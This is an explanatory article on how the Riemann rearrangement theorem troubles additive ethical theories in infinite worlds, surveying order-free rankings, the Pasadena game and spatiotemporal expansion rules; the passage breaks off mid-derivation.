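# The Riemann rearrangement problem for aggregating value in infinite worlds

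## How reordering changes an infinite sum of goods and bads

The Riemann rearrangement problem is a difficulty for ethical theories that measure the value of a world by adding up the values of its parts. If a world has infinitely many parts, the total can depend on the order in which they are added, which never happens with finitely many. The same goods and bads can have one total in one order, a different total in another, and no total in a third. The problem is named after a theorem about infinite series by the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann, although few of the philosophers who have written about the problem use the name.

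In this literature, a world is a complete way things could be, including everyone who ever lives. A location of value is anything that carries part of a world's value, such as a person, an experience, a time or a region of space. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, call a moral theory finitely additive if it ranks worlds with finitely many locations by the sum of the values at those locations. Their standard case is utilitarianism, with people as the locations and welfare as the value. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, define additivity a little more broadly, as a weighted sum over locations, so some locations can count for more than others.

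Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, argues that modern cosmology makes it likely that the universe is infinite, while granting that the field is in flux. A universe with infinitely many planets would almost certainly contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Anyone who thinks that value adds up then needs a way to say what the total is.

### Partial sums and two kinds of convergence

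Addition is defined for finitely many numbers, so mathematicians extend it to infinitely many by adding them in the order of a list. An enumeration of a world lists each of its locations exactly once, as first, second, third and so on. (Lauwers and Vallentyne assume throughout that such a list exists and that the value at each location is finite.) The nth partial sum is the total of the first n values on the list. If the partial sums settle towards a single number, the series converges and that number is its sum.

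Suppose the people in one world have welfare levels of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The partial sums are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and they converge to 1. In a second world, one person has 0.9 and everyone else has 0. Lauwers and Vallentyne take it as a basic principle that finite sums, where they exist, should decide the ranking, so the first world is better. Listing the people in a different order would not change either sum or the ranking.

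A series like this one is absolutely convergent, meaning that it still converges when every term is made positive. Its sum is the same in every order. A conditionally convergent series converges as written but fails to converge once all its terms are positive. The usual example is

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

which mathematicians call the alternating harmonic series. Its partial sums settle at the natural logarithm of 2, written ln 2, or about 0.693. With plus signs throughout, the partial sums grow past every bound.

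Moving finitely many terms of such a series doesn't change its sum, because the partial sums past the last moved term are the same as before. Only reordering infinitely many terms can change the sum. Ord draws this contrast for streams of utility in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025).

### Riemann's theorem

Riemann proved that the terms of any conditionally convergent series of real numbers can be reordered, using each term exactly once, so that the series converges to any chosen real number. He included the proof in a paper submitted in 1854 for his habilitation, the German qualification for university teaching, at Göttingen. The mathematician Richard Dedekind arranged for its publication in 1867, the year after Riemann died. Riemann credited Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet with noticing the difference between absolute and conditional convergence. Blass, Brendle and colleagues (2016), in *The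 Rearrangement Number*, checked the Dirichlet paper that Riemann cited and did not find the rearrangements there, so that part seems to be Riemann's own.

The proof is a procedure that starts by sorting the terms into two queues, one positive and one negative, each in its original order, and choosing a target sum.

1. Take positive terms from the front of their queue until the running total first passes the target.
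2. Take negative terms from the front of theirs until the running total first drops below it.
3. Go back to the first step and repeat without end.

The remaining terms in either queue can always bring the total back across the target, because the positive terms and the negative terms each have an infinite total. If both totals were finite, the series would be absolutely convergent. If only one were infinite, the series would diverge to infinity instead of converging. Removing finitely many terms leaves both totals infinite. Every term is eventually used, since each run takes at least one term from the front of its queue.

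The running total also converges to the target. Each run stops at the first term that takes the total past the target, so the total overshoots by no more than the size of that term. The terms of a convergent series shrink towards zero, so the overshoots do too.

Applied to the alternating harmonic series with a target of 1.5, the recipe begins with 1 + 1/3 + 1/5, which makes 1.533. Subtracting 1/2 brings the total down to 1.033. The next five positive terms, from 1/7 to 1/15, raise it to 1.522, and subtracting 1/4 lowers it to 1.272. Five more positive terms raise it to 1.514. The overshoots shrink from 0.033 to 0.022 to 0.014. The same method works for larger targets but takes many more terms. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, *The Riemann rearrangement theorem*, use a target of 1868 for a version of this series with the signs reversed. The first run of positive terms alone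 would need more than 10^1622 terms, though this doesn't affect the proof.

Small changes to the procedure can prevent the sum from converging. If the target rises from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on, with one negative term added each time the total passes the target, the total goes to infinity. If positive terms are added until the total is above 1, then negative terms until it is below −1, and this repeats, the total oscillates without a limit. Simple reorderings can also change the sum. Gilula (2021), in *A Class of Simple Rearrangements of the Alternating Harmonic Series*, cites a 1975 result by J. H. Smith which implies that swapping terms in pairs is enough to reach any target. In one of Gilula's own examples, swapping each odd-numbered term with the term at twice its number, and leaving the others in place, reduces the sum from ln 2 to a quarter of ln 2, about 0.173.

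### The alternating series as a population

Now suppose each term is the value of a person's life. Person 1 has a life worth 1, person 2 a life worth −1/2, person 3 a life worth 1/3, and so on, with good lives at the odd numbers and bad lives at the even ones. Added in this order, the values sum to about 0.693.

But the numbers are only labels, and another list might take one good life and then two bad ones, over and over:

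1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

Combining each good life with the bad life right after it gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, then 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, then 1/5 − 1/10 = 1/10. This leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is the original series with every term halved. The total has therefore dropped to 0.347, although no one's life has changed.

There is a general formula for lists of this type. If each round takes p good lives and then q bad ones, the total is

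ln 2 + ½ ln(p/q).

In *Rearranging the Alternating Harmonic Series*, Riddle calls this an old result that is not well known, and derives it briefly. Write H(k) for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. After m rounds, the list has covered mp good lives, worth H(2mp) − ½H(mp) in total, and mq bad lives, worth −½H(mq). For large k, H(k) is very close to ln k plus a constant of about 0.577. The constant appears once with a plus sign and twice, halved, with a minus sign, so it cancels. The number of rounds also cancels, which leaves the formula ln 2 + ½ ln(p/q).

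| Good lives per round (p) | Bad lives per round (q) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.347 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 36 | −1.099 |

A list with four bad lives for every good one leaves out no good lives and adds no bad ones. There are infinitely many of both, so each good life still appears, only further down the list than before. The lists differ in how many bad lives come before a given good life, and in the infinite case that is enough to change the limit. Depending on the list, this population is better than, equally as good as, or worse than a world in which the same people all have lives worth exactly 0.

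Lauwers and Vallentyne hold that when the locations are people, who have no natural order, a sum exists only if the series converges absolutely. Their example is 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/5 + …, which comes to about 0.307 as written but goes to infinity if two positive terms come before the first negative term, three more before the second, and so on. On their view this series has no sum, and the figure of 0.307 merely reflects the order in which the terms were written. They treat times differently because times have a natural order.

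### Worlds whose values do not shrink

Riemann's theorem applies only where the values approach zero, and real populations are not much like that, since a person's headache is no milder because they are counted later. Bostrom calls a world "canonically infinite" if, for some fixed positive amount ε, it contains infinitely many locations with a value of at least ε and infinitely many with a value of −ε or lower. He thinks the actual world is probably like this.

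A canonically infinite world has no finite total in any order. Partial sums can converge only if the values being added shrink toward zero, and in such a world infinitely many locations have values of size ε or more. Reordering can still make the partial sums rise without limit, by placing enough goods after each bad, or fall without limit, by placing enough bads after each good.

A theorist might instead ask which of two worlds comes out ahead as the count goes on, which doesn't require a finite total. The economists Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed such a rule in 1965 for comparing futures, which Lauwers and Vallentyne discuss as the catching-up criterion. One subtracts the second world's value from the first's at each location and follows the partial sums of the differences. The first world is at least as good if the lower limit of those sums is zero or more, which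 means roughly that they eventually stay above any given negative number.

Order matters here too, as Lauwers and Vallentyne show with a world where infinitely many people have a value of 1 and infinitely many a value of −1. They compare it with a world where the same people all have 0. One way of listing the first world is

(1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, …), with partial sums 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, …

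These stay positive and drift upwards, so the first world is better. The same people also fit the list

(−1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, …), with partial sums −1, −2, −1, −2, −3, −2, …

and now it is worse. Both lists contain everybody. The first calls up the people with positive values two at a time and those with negative values one at a time, and the second does the reverse. One cannot repair the criterion by asking only that some favourable list exist, because then each of the two worlds would be better than the other.

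Riemann's theorem can also apply again at this stage, because the criterion uses the differences in value between worlds, and these may shrink even when the values themselves do not. Suppose everyone in one world has a value of 10, and in another the same people have 10 + 1, 10 − 1/2, 10 + 1/3, 10 − 1/4 and so on. Both totals are infinite. The differences form the alternating harmonic series, so by the figures in the table, the second world is ahead by 0.693 when the people are listed in one order and behind by 1.099 when they are listed in another.

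Bostrom is chiefly concerned with a different problem that infinite worlds create for additive theories. A finite good deed adds nothing to an infinite quantity, so by ordinary infinite arithmetic no human action changes the value of the world. Comparing worlds by their differences partly answers this worry, because the difference still includes the good deed's effect. But when there are infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses, the comparison may require putting them in order, and there is no obvious way to order people. *Infinite utility* (2021), a paper on which locations are morally basic, also observes that many of the principles proposed for ranking infinite worlds are sensitive to order, although people have no natural order.

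Defenders of an additive theory can either make only those comparisons that come out the same whatever order the values are added in, and accept that some pairs of worlds will be unranked, or treat one order as correct. The most plausible candidate is an order based on time and space, but they would then need to explain why that order matters morally.

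## Comparisons that hold in every order

A theorist who refuses to favour any order can still compare many infinite worlds. She can add up the differences between two worlds location by location, as the catching-up criterion does, but rank one world above the other only if the sum favours it in every order. In an example from *Infinite aggregation and risk* (Wilkinson 2020), someone can rescue either one person or five others, and infinitely many further people exist either way. If each survivor has a value of 1, both totals are infinite, but the outcomes differ at only six locations. The differences sum to 4 in favour of rescuing the five in every order, because the difference at every other location is zero.

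### Adding gains and losses separately

The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a principle of this kind in 1997, called SBI1, for "strengthened basic idea one". The basic idea was that a world is better if it contains more value in every finite set of locations. That is too strict, since one small set where the other world does better blocks the verdict. SBI1 considers only finite sets that are large enough, and it needs no enumeration because sets have no order. As Lauwers and Vallentyne state it, world U is better than world V if they have exactly the same locations and one can add finitely many locations to any finite set to reach a set where U leads by at least some positive amount k and keeps a lead of at least k however many more locations one adds.

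The amount k is needed for cases like (1, 1, 1, 1, …) compared with (0, 3/2, 5/4, 9/8, …). The differences are 1, −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and so on, which sum to 0. The first world has the higher total in every finite set that includes the first location, but its lead shrinks towards zero as the set grows. Without k, the first world would count as better when the two should be equally good.

Lauwers and Vallentyne prove that SBI1 is equivalent to a simpler principle, Differential Betterness, and recommend using that instead. One subtracts V from U at each location, adds all the positive differences to get the gains G, and adds all the negative ones to get the losses L. Each of these sums contains numbers of only one sign, so each has the same value, finite or infinite, in every order. There are four cases:

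1. If G and L are both finite, U is better when G + L is above zero and worse when it is below zero. (A companion principle, Differential Indifference, makes the worlds equally good when it is exactly zero.)
2. If G is infinite and L is finite, U is better.
3. If G is finite and L is infinite, V is better.
4. If both are infinite, there is no verdict.

The two principles agree. If the total losses are infinite, adding enough of them to any finite set cancels U's lead there, so SBI1 never favours U. If the total losses are finite and the gains exceed them, some finite set contains enough gains to outweigh all the losses, and adding more locations cannot reverse U's lead.

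| First world | Second world | Differences | G | L | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, … | 1, 1/4, 1/9, … | 1, −1/4, −1/9, … | 1 | −0.645 | First, by 0.355 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 1, 3, 1, 1, … | 1, −1, 1, 1, … | ∞ | −1 | First |
| 3, 2, 3, 2, … | 4, 0, 4, 0, … | −1, 2, −1, 2, … | ∞ | −∞ | No verdict |

In the top row, the squares of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to π²/6, or about 1.645, so both worlds have finite totals and the ranking follows those totals. In the middle row, both totals are infinite, but Bostrom points out that the first world has more value in any set of three or more locations. In the bottom row, the partial sums are −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3 and so on, which rise overall. Listing three losses of 1 for every gain of 2 makes them fall overall instead.

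Bostrom considers SBI1 too weak to solve his problem because it cannot rank two worlds when each is better than the other at infinitely many locations by amounts that do not shrink. Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, gives an example with an infinite line of babies, one for each integer. One act gives a value of 9 to every baby with a positive number and 0 to the rest, and the other gives every baby 1. No order-free rule can rank these acts, and reducing the 9 to 1.1 makes no difference, although many people would expect it to. Meacham replies that this expectation treats the two halves of the line as equally large, which one might reasonably question when both are infinite.

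### Deriving the rule

Lauwers and Vallentyne derive Differential Betterness from four principles:

- **Transitivity:** if U is at least as good as V and V at least as good as W, the same holds of U and W.
- **Sum:** if both worlds have finite totals, the totals decide the ranking.
- **Loose Pareto:** if U has at least as much value as V at every location, U is at least as good as V.
- **Zero Independence:** U is at least as good as V if and only if U + W is at least as good as V + W, where one adds W to each world location by location.

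By Sum, raising one location to 1 improves a world that has 0 everywhere. By Loose Pareto, raising all the other locations to 1 as well gives a world that is at least as good, so by Transitivity a world of ones is better than a world of zeros. Zero Independence extends this to worlds with infinite totals, because one can subtract the same world from both sides of a comparison. The result is Strong Pareto, the principle that a world is better overall than another if it is better at some location and worse at none.

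The middle row of the table shows the rest of the derivation. By Zero Independence, ranking the row's two worlds is the same as ranking the gains alone, (1, 0, 1, 1, …), against the losses alone, written as positive numbers, (0, 1, 0, 0, …). The losses total 1, so by Sum they are exactly as good as (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/8, …), which also totals 1. The gains are larger than this at every location except the second, where both are 0. So by Strong Pareto the gains outweigh the losses, and the first world is better. The same construction works whenever the gains are infinite and the losses finite, since one can always spread a finite loss thinly enough over the locations that gain.

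When both are infinite, the four principles leave the ranking open. Lauwers and Vallentyne prove this by constructing complete rankings that satisfy all four, some with U ahead and others with V ahead. They think such worlds are incomparable if the locations have no natural order, and they show that this follows if one more principle, Restricted Transfers, is added. Under this principle, a world that is better than another must remain better after any number of transfers, even infinitely many, that move value from a location above zero to one below zero without pushing either past zero.

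In the list of differences −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on, each gain of 2 can cancel two losses of 1. Because there are infinitely many of both, the transfers can turn the list into zeros. So if the list were better than a world of zeros, the world of zeros would be better than itself. Lauwers and Vallentyne find the principle plausible but do not defend it. Someone who doubts that infinitely many transfers preserve a ranking can still accept Differential Betterness and leave the fourth case open.

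### Whether only differences count

The derivation relies mainly on Zero Independence, which allows worlds without finite totals to be ranked using finite sums. Every additive theory satisfies it when there are finitely many locations, because U has a larger total than V exactly when the differences U − V sum to more than zero. Zero Independence also makes the zero point of each location's scale irrelevant to the ranking. If someone has 10 in U and 5 in V, measuring from a point three units higher gives 7 and 2, and Lauwers and Vallentyne argue that this change shouldn't affect how the worlds are ranked.

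An egalitarian would disagree. With only two people, the worlds (1, 0) and (0, 1) seem equally good. Adding 5 to the first person's value in both gives (6, 0) and (5, 1), and an egalitarian will prefer the second because it is more equal. Lauwers and Vallentyne set this objection aside because they ask only how people who already believe that value adds up should extend that belief to infinite worlds.

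An additive theorist could also object, because Zero Independence conflicts with the idea that only the pattern of values matters. Take a world with the values …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … and raise the value at every location by 1. The four principles imply that this is an improvement, yet the new world contains the same values, each shifted by one place. Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero count the two worlds as equally good. Finite cases can't help decide the matter, because raising every value in a finite list changes the set of values. Lauwers and Vallentyne find Zero Independence the more plausible principle here, but accept that one can consistently deny it.

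### Taking expectations before adding

People rarely know exactly which world an act will produce, so they need to compare gambles as well as worlds. Bostrom notes that a ranking of worlds is not enough for this. To choose between a sure outcome and a gamble on something better or worse, people need to know how much better and how much worse. Tarsney and Wilkinson observe that the mere possibility of an infinite future makes expected totals infinite or undefined for every option, so these totals do not help either.

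Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, suggests taking expectations at each location before adding anything up. For each act, one averages the possible values at a location, weighted by their probabilities. One then subtracts the second act's average from the first's, and adds these differences across all locations. The first act is better if the series converges absolutely to a sum above zero. (Meacham notes that Arntzenius offers this only briefly, as an alternative to a main proposal that uses expanding regions of space and time.)

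Suppose an act is certain to give one person 5 extra units of value, while at every other location a separate fair coin flip raises or lowers value by 1. With probability 1, infinitely many locations gain and infinitely many lose, so Differential Betterness cannot rank the outcome against doing nothing. But the expected differences, 5 for the one person and 0 everywhere else, sum to 5 in every order, so the act is better than doing nothing.

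Wilkinson objects with an example about a new energy source. In a simplified version, people belong to groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Exactly one group benefits: the first with probability 1/2, the second with 1/4, the third with 1/8, and so on. Each member of the benefiting group gains 2. Earlier groups are unaffected, and every later group suffers pollution worth −1 in total, shared equally among its members. Every outcome therefore combines a finite gain with an infinite loss, and is worse than not using the energy source.

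Yet everyone's expected change is positive. The person in the first group has a 1/2 chance of gaining 2, for an expected gain of 1. Each member of the second group has a 1/4 chance of gaining 2 and a 1/2 chance of losing 1/2, for an expected gain of 1/4. Each member of the third group has an expected gain of 1/16. The groups' total expected gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which sum to 2, so by Arntzenius's criterion people should use the energy source.

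Wilkinson thinks an act cannot be the better choice if it is guaranteed to make the world worse, and proposes adding the differences within each outcome first, then taking the expectation. This gives minus infinity for the energy source, so it requires giving up the energy source even though every person has better prospects with it. Wilkinson concedes that some readers may find this harder to accept. The method gives no verdict in the coin example, where the sum within each outcome depends on the order. Both methods add the same probability-weighted gains and losses, one location by location and the other outcome by outcome, so they disagree because the order affects the sum.

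### Matching locations across worlds

All these methods assume that each location in one world has exactly one partner in the other. Meacham shows that the verdict can depend on the pairing. Suppose infinitely many babies have a value of 2, infinitely many have −1, and stealing everyone's candy would lower each value by 1. If one pairs each baby with itself, not stealing is better by 1 at every location. If one pairs the rich babies in each outcome with the poor babies in the other, the differences alternate between 4 and −2, and there is no verdict. Meacham requires a one-to-one pairing that stays as close as possible to ordinary judgements about who is who, and if several pairings are equally close, they must all agree. *Infinite utility* instead defends pairing people by when they were born, regardless of who they are, which ranks many pairs of worlds that are incomparable if one pairs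 particular individuals.

Some people may exist in only one of the worlds. Meacham treats a missing person as having a value of 0, but this makes the ranking depend on where zero is set. A world where one person has 3 is better than a world where that person and another have 1 each. Adding 10 to each existing person's value reverses the ranking, because the totals become 13 and 22. Zero Independence avoids this problem only because it is restricted to worlds with the same locations.

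The choice of location matters too. Meacham returns to the population with values 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, which has no order-free total. If the locations are consecutive pairs of people, their values are 1/2, 1/12, 1/30 and so on, and the sum converges absolutely to ln 2. If each location is instead a group containing the next good life and the next 36 bad ones, the sum converges absolutely to about −1.099. So a sum that is the same in every order of the groups may still depend on the grouping, and an additive theory needs an independent reason to treat people, moments or anything else as its basic locations.

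### The Pasadena game

The same difficulty arises for a single person choosing whether to play a game. Nover and Hájek's *Vexing expectations* (2004) introduced the Pasadena game, in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The payoffs are 2, −2, 8/3, −4, …, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, …, the terms of the alternating harmonic series. Arntzenius's method cannot help, because it requires an expected value at each location, and the player doesn't have one.

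The terms sum to ln 2, or about 0.693, when added in the order of the tosses. Taking two positive terms for each negative one gives 1.04 instead (Vallentyne and Lauwers 2014, *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*). The toss order is the natural choice, since the possible payoffs come up in that order as the game goes on. *Putting Expectations in Order* argues that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order, and that the problem is that it gives the game several conflicting values. But a gamble is ordinarily defined by its payoffs and their probabilities, and a list of these has no built-in order. A single spin of a wheel with slices of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on could offer the same prizes at the same odds, with no tosses to order them.

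The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has a better argument for ln 2, which does not depend on the coin. As the number of plays grows, the probability that the average payoff falls within any given margin of ln 2, however small, approaches 1. Easwaran calls ln 2 the game's weak expected value. Someone who pays slightly more than this per play will almost certainly be behind after enough plays, and someone who pays slightly less will almost certainly be ahead. Vallentyne and Lauwers explain that this amounts to adding the terms in order of payoff size, which in this game matches the order of the tosses.

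Easwaran's proposal is tentative, and its guarantee is weaker than the usual one. For an ordinary gamble, the average over an endless series of plays settles at the expected value with probability 1, but in the Pasadena game it never settles, because rare, huge payoffs keep shifting it. It is also unclear why someone who will play only once should care about the average over many plays. Vallentyne and Lauwers nonetheless find the proposal compelling.

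The philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expectations compare gambles without choosing an order, using the same subtraction that Differential Betterness uses for worlds. One subtracts the payoffs of two gambles in each possible state, such as "first heads on toss 3", and takes the expected value of the differences. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game in every state, so its relative expectation is 1 in any order, and it is better. The standard axioms of decision theory do not imply this ranking. Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, report Terrence Fine's proof that the axioms allow any finite values for the two games, including a higher value for Pasadena. *Perplexing Expectations* raises the possibility that further axioms could settle the matter. But relative expectations cannot show whether the Pasadena game is worth playing at all, because not playing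 pays zero, and subtracting zero leaves the original series.

Peterson (2013), in *A Generalization of the Pasadena Puzzle*, uses Riemann's theorem to construct the same puzzle for an act whose consequences are completely predictable, and finds that many of the proposed solutions no longer work. Meacham explains why Easwaran's approach does not carry over to populations. In a gamble, ignoring all payoffs above a certain size leaves a sum that converges absolutely, because the probabilities add up to no more than 1. In a population, each life counts in full, so ignoring values above a certain size can still leave infinitely many good and bad lives whose sum depends on the order.

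## Using time and space to fix the order

Order-free rules such as SBI1 give no verdict when gains and losses are both infinite. Vallentyne and Kagan responded by using an order that the locations already have. Bostrom reports that they suggested regions of time and space arguably have an "essential natural order", while people and states of nature do not.

*Value without Absolute Convergence* (Lauwers and Vallentyne 2011) describes times as having an order and definite distances between them. The second of January comes after the first and before the third, whatever happens on those days. People have no such order. One can list them by height, name or place of birth, but a person could have lacked any of these features, and no list is more correct than the others. Sorting by height can also give even a narrow range of heights an infinite total value, because an infinite universe may contain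 infinitely many people whose heights fall within the same millimetre.

### Times with and without a beginning

In the simplest case, time has a first moment. Bostrom imagines an immortal person whose days have the values (3, 2, 3, 2, …) in one world and (4, 0, 4, 0, …) in another. Differential Betterness cannot rank these worlds. But the days come in a fixed order, and the first world's running total is higher from the fourth day onwards. Under the criterion economists call overtaking, one stream of value is better than another if its running total stays higher from some time on. Overtaking sets no minimum size for the lead, so it ranks (1, 1, 1, 1, …) above (0, 3/2, 5/4, 9/8, …), even though the lead shrinks towards zero. The catching-up criterion ranks these two streams as equally good.

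Now suppose the immortal has always existed, and the daily values are (…, 3, 2, 3, 2, …) in one world and (…, 4, 0, 4, 0, …) in the other. There is no first day to count from, and by any day the person has had an infinite amount of value in both worlds. Vallentyne and Kagan's rule for such cases, which Bostrom calls SBI2, uses bounded regions, which here are unbroken runs of days. One world is better than another if any bounded region can be expanded until the first world has more value in it, and the first world still has more however much further the region is expanded.

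The first world is ahead by 1 over each pair of neighbouring days, so it leads by m over any run of 2m days. Over a run of 2m + 1 days it leads by at least m − 1, and its lead is smallest when the run begins and ends on days when it loses 1. The first world therefore has more value in every run of four or more days, so SBI2 ranks it higher.

The runs of days have to be unbroken, because selecting mostly days when the first world loses would reverse the verdict. Lauwers and Vallentyne defend this restriction by arguing that nobody can have the value of two days without having the value of the days between them.

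Even an unbroken run of days can extend further in one direction than the other. Suppose every past day of a life has a value of −1 and every future day a value of 2. The total goes to minus infinity if we add three past days for each future day, and to plus infinity if we add one for one. Lauwers and Vallentyne allow only expansions that stay symmetrical about a fixed point, because time without a beginning or end extends equally in both directions. They conclude that this life is infinitely good, but admit that the claim is controversial.

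### Expansionism

The same idea works for space and time together. *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (Askell, 2018) states the resulting view, Expansionism, in a form adapted from Arntzenius, whose own version ranks acts by their expected value. A uniform expansion is a sequence of finite regions, each inside the next, that together cover all of space and time. Each region extends the previous one by the same distance in every spatial direction and by equal stretches of time before and after. One world is better than another if, in every uniform expansion, it has the higher total value in all regions after some point.

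In one of Askell's examples, an endless sea contains infinitely many islands with four inhabitants each. In the Clement world, three people on every island are happy and one is miserable. In the Stormy world, one is happy and three are miserable. Each world contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, and nobody exists in both, so there is no obvious way to pair the people. But one can pair the islands by their place in the sea, and each island that the region takes in adds to Clement's lead. Expansionism therefore ranks Clement higher. (Askell finds that verdict intuitive but rejects Expansionism on moral grounds.)

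### Whether the centre matters

Riemann's problem returns if the regions can grow unevenly. Suppose that, for every positive whole number n, there is a good of 1/n at n metres to the right of some point and a bad of −1/n at n metres to the left. A region that reaches r metres each way has a total of 0. A region that reaches 2r metres to the right and r to the left has a total of H(2r) − H(r), where H(k) again stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. As r grows, this tends to ln 2, the sum of the alternating harmonic series. If the regions reach c times as far to the right as to the left, the total tends to ln c, so a suitable choice of c produces any finite total.

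Uniform expansion excludes these regions, and the limit is then the same from every centre. A region of radius r centred c metres to the right has a total of H(r + c) − H(r − c). With c = 1, this total is 0.191 at a radius of 10 metres and 0.020 at 100 metres, and it tends to 0. Lauwers and Vallentyne prove that the centre never affects the limit when the locations lie along a single line and their values shrink to zero with distance. Moving the centre removes a fixed number of locations at one edge of the region and adds the same number at the other, and the values at both edges shrink to zero as the region grows. In three dimensions, the number of locations near the edge grows with r², so the same argument requires values that shrink faster than 1/r².

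Expansionism still cannot rank this world against an empty one, because it considers only which world has the higher total, however small the difference. This world's total is always slightly higher when the region expands from a centre on the right, and always slightly lower when it expands from a centre on the left. Lauwers and Vallentyne compare the limits of the totals, so the two worlds are equally good on their rule. That seems the better answer, since the difference shrinks to zero whichever centre is used.

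When the values do not shrink, even the limits differ from centre to centre. If there is a good of 1 at every metre to the right of a point and a bad of −1 at every metre to the left, the total measured from that point is 0. If the centre is c metres to the right, where c is a whole number, a region reaching r metres each way contains r + c goods and r − c bads once r is larger than c, so its total is 2c. A centre 50 metres to the right gives 100, and a centre 50 metres to the left gives −100. Neither Expansionism nor the rule about limits can rank this world against an empty one. Lauwers and Vallentyne get the same result for a life with −1 on every past day and 1 on every future day. They think it is right to call the value of such a life "radically indeterminate".

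Bostrom also considers ranking worlds by their average value per unit of space and time. The average here is 0 whichever centre is chosen. But no finite gain can change an average over an infinite world, so by this method saving a life would add no value.

### A puzzle about weight

Lee's *A Puzzle about Sums* applies Riemann's theorem to weight, using a case from the philosopher Øystein Linnebo. A scale holds infinitely many iron balls, weighing 1, 1/3, 1/5 kg and so on, and infinitely many balloons, which lift 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 kg and so on. Linnebo thinks the scale's reading depends on the order in which the items go on.

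Lee rejects this, partly because of an objection from Daniel Hoek. Suppose the items go on in the usual order, so that the scale reads 0.693 kg, and someone then repeatedly removes two balls and then one balloon. The weights taken off sum to 1.040 kg, so the empty scale should read −0.347 kg. Hoek himself thinks the infinite weight and the infinite lift cancel, leaving 0. Lee replies that infinitely many 5,000 kg elephants, each tied to a balloon that lifts 10 grams, would then weigh nothing either, which hardly anyone would accept if each elephant swallowed its balloon.

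Lee adds up the weight within expanding spheres of space. A collection weighs x if, for every point in space, the weight within a distance d of that point tends to x as d increases. If the totals around every point grow without limit, the weight is infinite, and if the limit differs between points, the weight is undefined. When the iron balls and balloons stand in a row in the usual order, they weigh 0.693 kg. When they are rearranged so that longer and longer runs of iron balls separate the balloons, their total weight can be infinite. Lee therefore accepts that moving the items can change their total weight, but denies that the order in which they are weighed can.

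Lee chooses space because it makes sense to ask how much weight is in a room, but not how much is in an hour. Distance travelled, by contrast, adds up over time, and Lee suggests that value adds up over space and time together. The method works only if the items share a space. If every ball and balloon were in a separate universe, with no distances between them, Lee thinks their values would have no sum.

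### Wilkinson's version

Wilkinson's version of Expansionism also uses balls, but they extend through both space and time. The distance d between two points is defined by d² = Δx² + Δt², where Δx is their separation in space and Δt is their separation in time. One world is better than another if, for every centre, its total value within the ball stays higher once the radius is large enough, and the two are equally good if, for every centre, the totals stay exactly equal once the radius is large enough.

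Wilkinson shows that this rule does not rank the options in some ordinary choices. Suppose a kingdom will last for ever and its queen must pick the date of a yearly festival worth 1. Choosing a date half a year later makes the first festival worth 1.01 and changes nothing else. The later date's total is about 1 behind whenever the growing radius has just reached a festival on the earlier date, and 0.01 ahead whenever it has just reached one on the later date. Because the lead changes twice a year for ever, the rule ranks neither date above the other.

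Wilkinson therefore proposes adding up the lead over all radii, which gives the area between the graphs of the two totals. One world is better if this area goes to plus infinity for every choice of centre, and the worlds are equally good if it stays within finite bounds. The later festival is behind by 0.99 for half of each year and ahead by 0.01 for the other half, a net loss of 0.49 a year, so the earlier date is better.

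The new rule settles fewer cases than Wilkinson claims. For example, it cannot rank a family's choice between keeping its yearly Christmas at the old house and moving it to a new house at a distance b. A growing ball centred on the old house reaches the new house's Christmas in year t about b²/(2t) later than it would reach the same Christmas at the old house. These delays shrink like the terms of the harmonic series, so they add up to infinity. The area is therefore infinite, whereas Wilkinson holds that it stays finite, which would make the two worlds equally good. The rule favours staying if the ball is centred on the old house and moving if it is centred on the new one, so the choice is unranked.

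A more serious case involves random effects. Helping someone across a road can change which children strangers conceive that evening, and through them an endless series of later events. If these effects are as likely to be good as bad, the running total of the differences is a random walk, which keeps returning to zero. Comparing totals then cannot rank helping against not helping, however many lives the act saved at the start. The area never settles on one sign either, although Wilkinson argues that it must go to plus or minus infinity. At any late stage it is very likely to be large, but about equally likely to be positive or negative. By the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, the probability that the area eventually falls below every negative bound is either 0 or 1. It cannot be 0, because at every late stage there is a chance of about one half that the area is large and negative. The same holds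 for positive bounds, so the area keeps swinging without limit in both directions, and the modified rule cannot rank the options either.

### Time against space

A uniform expansion grows equally in every direction of space and equally into the past and the future, but this doesn't settle how fast it grows in space compared with time. A case James Cain published in 1995 shows that this ratio can matter. In a version on a line, there is one person for every metre, and everyone lives forever from the same first moment. Suffering starts at one point and spreads in both directions at v metres a year. Each person has a value of 1 per year until it reaches them, and −1 per year from then on.

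Let the region grow at s metres a year, so that after T years it extends sT metres each way. It then contains 2sT people over T years, or 2sT² years of life. If s is greater than v, the suffering stays inside the region and accounts for vT² of those years, which leaves a total of

2sT² − 2vT² = 2(s − v)T².

If s is less than v, the suffering leaves the region behind. A person x metres from the starting point has x/v good years and T − x/v bad ones. Adding this up for everyone within sT metres gives

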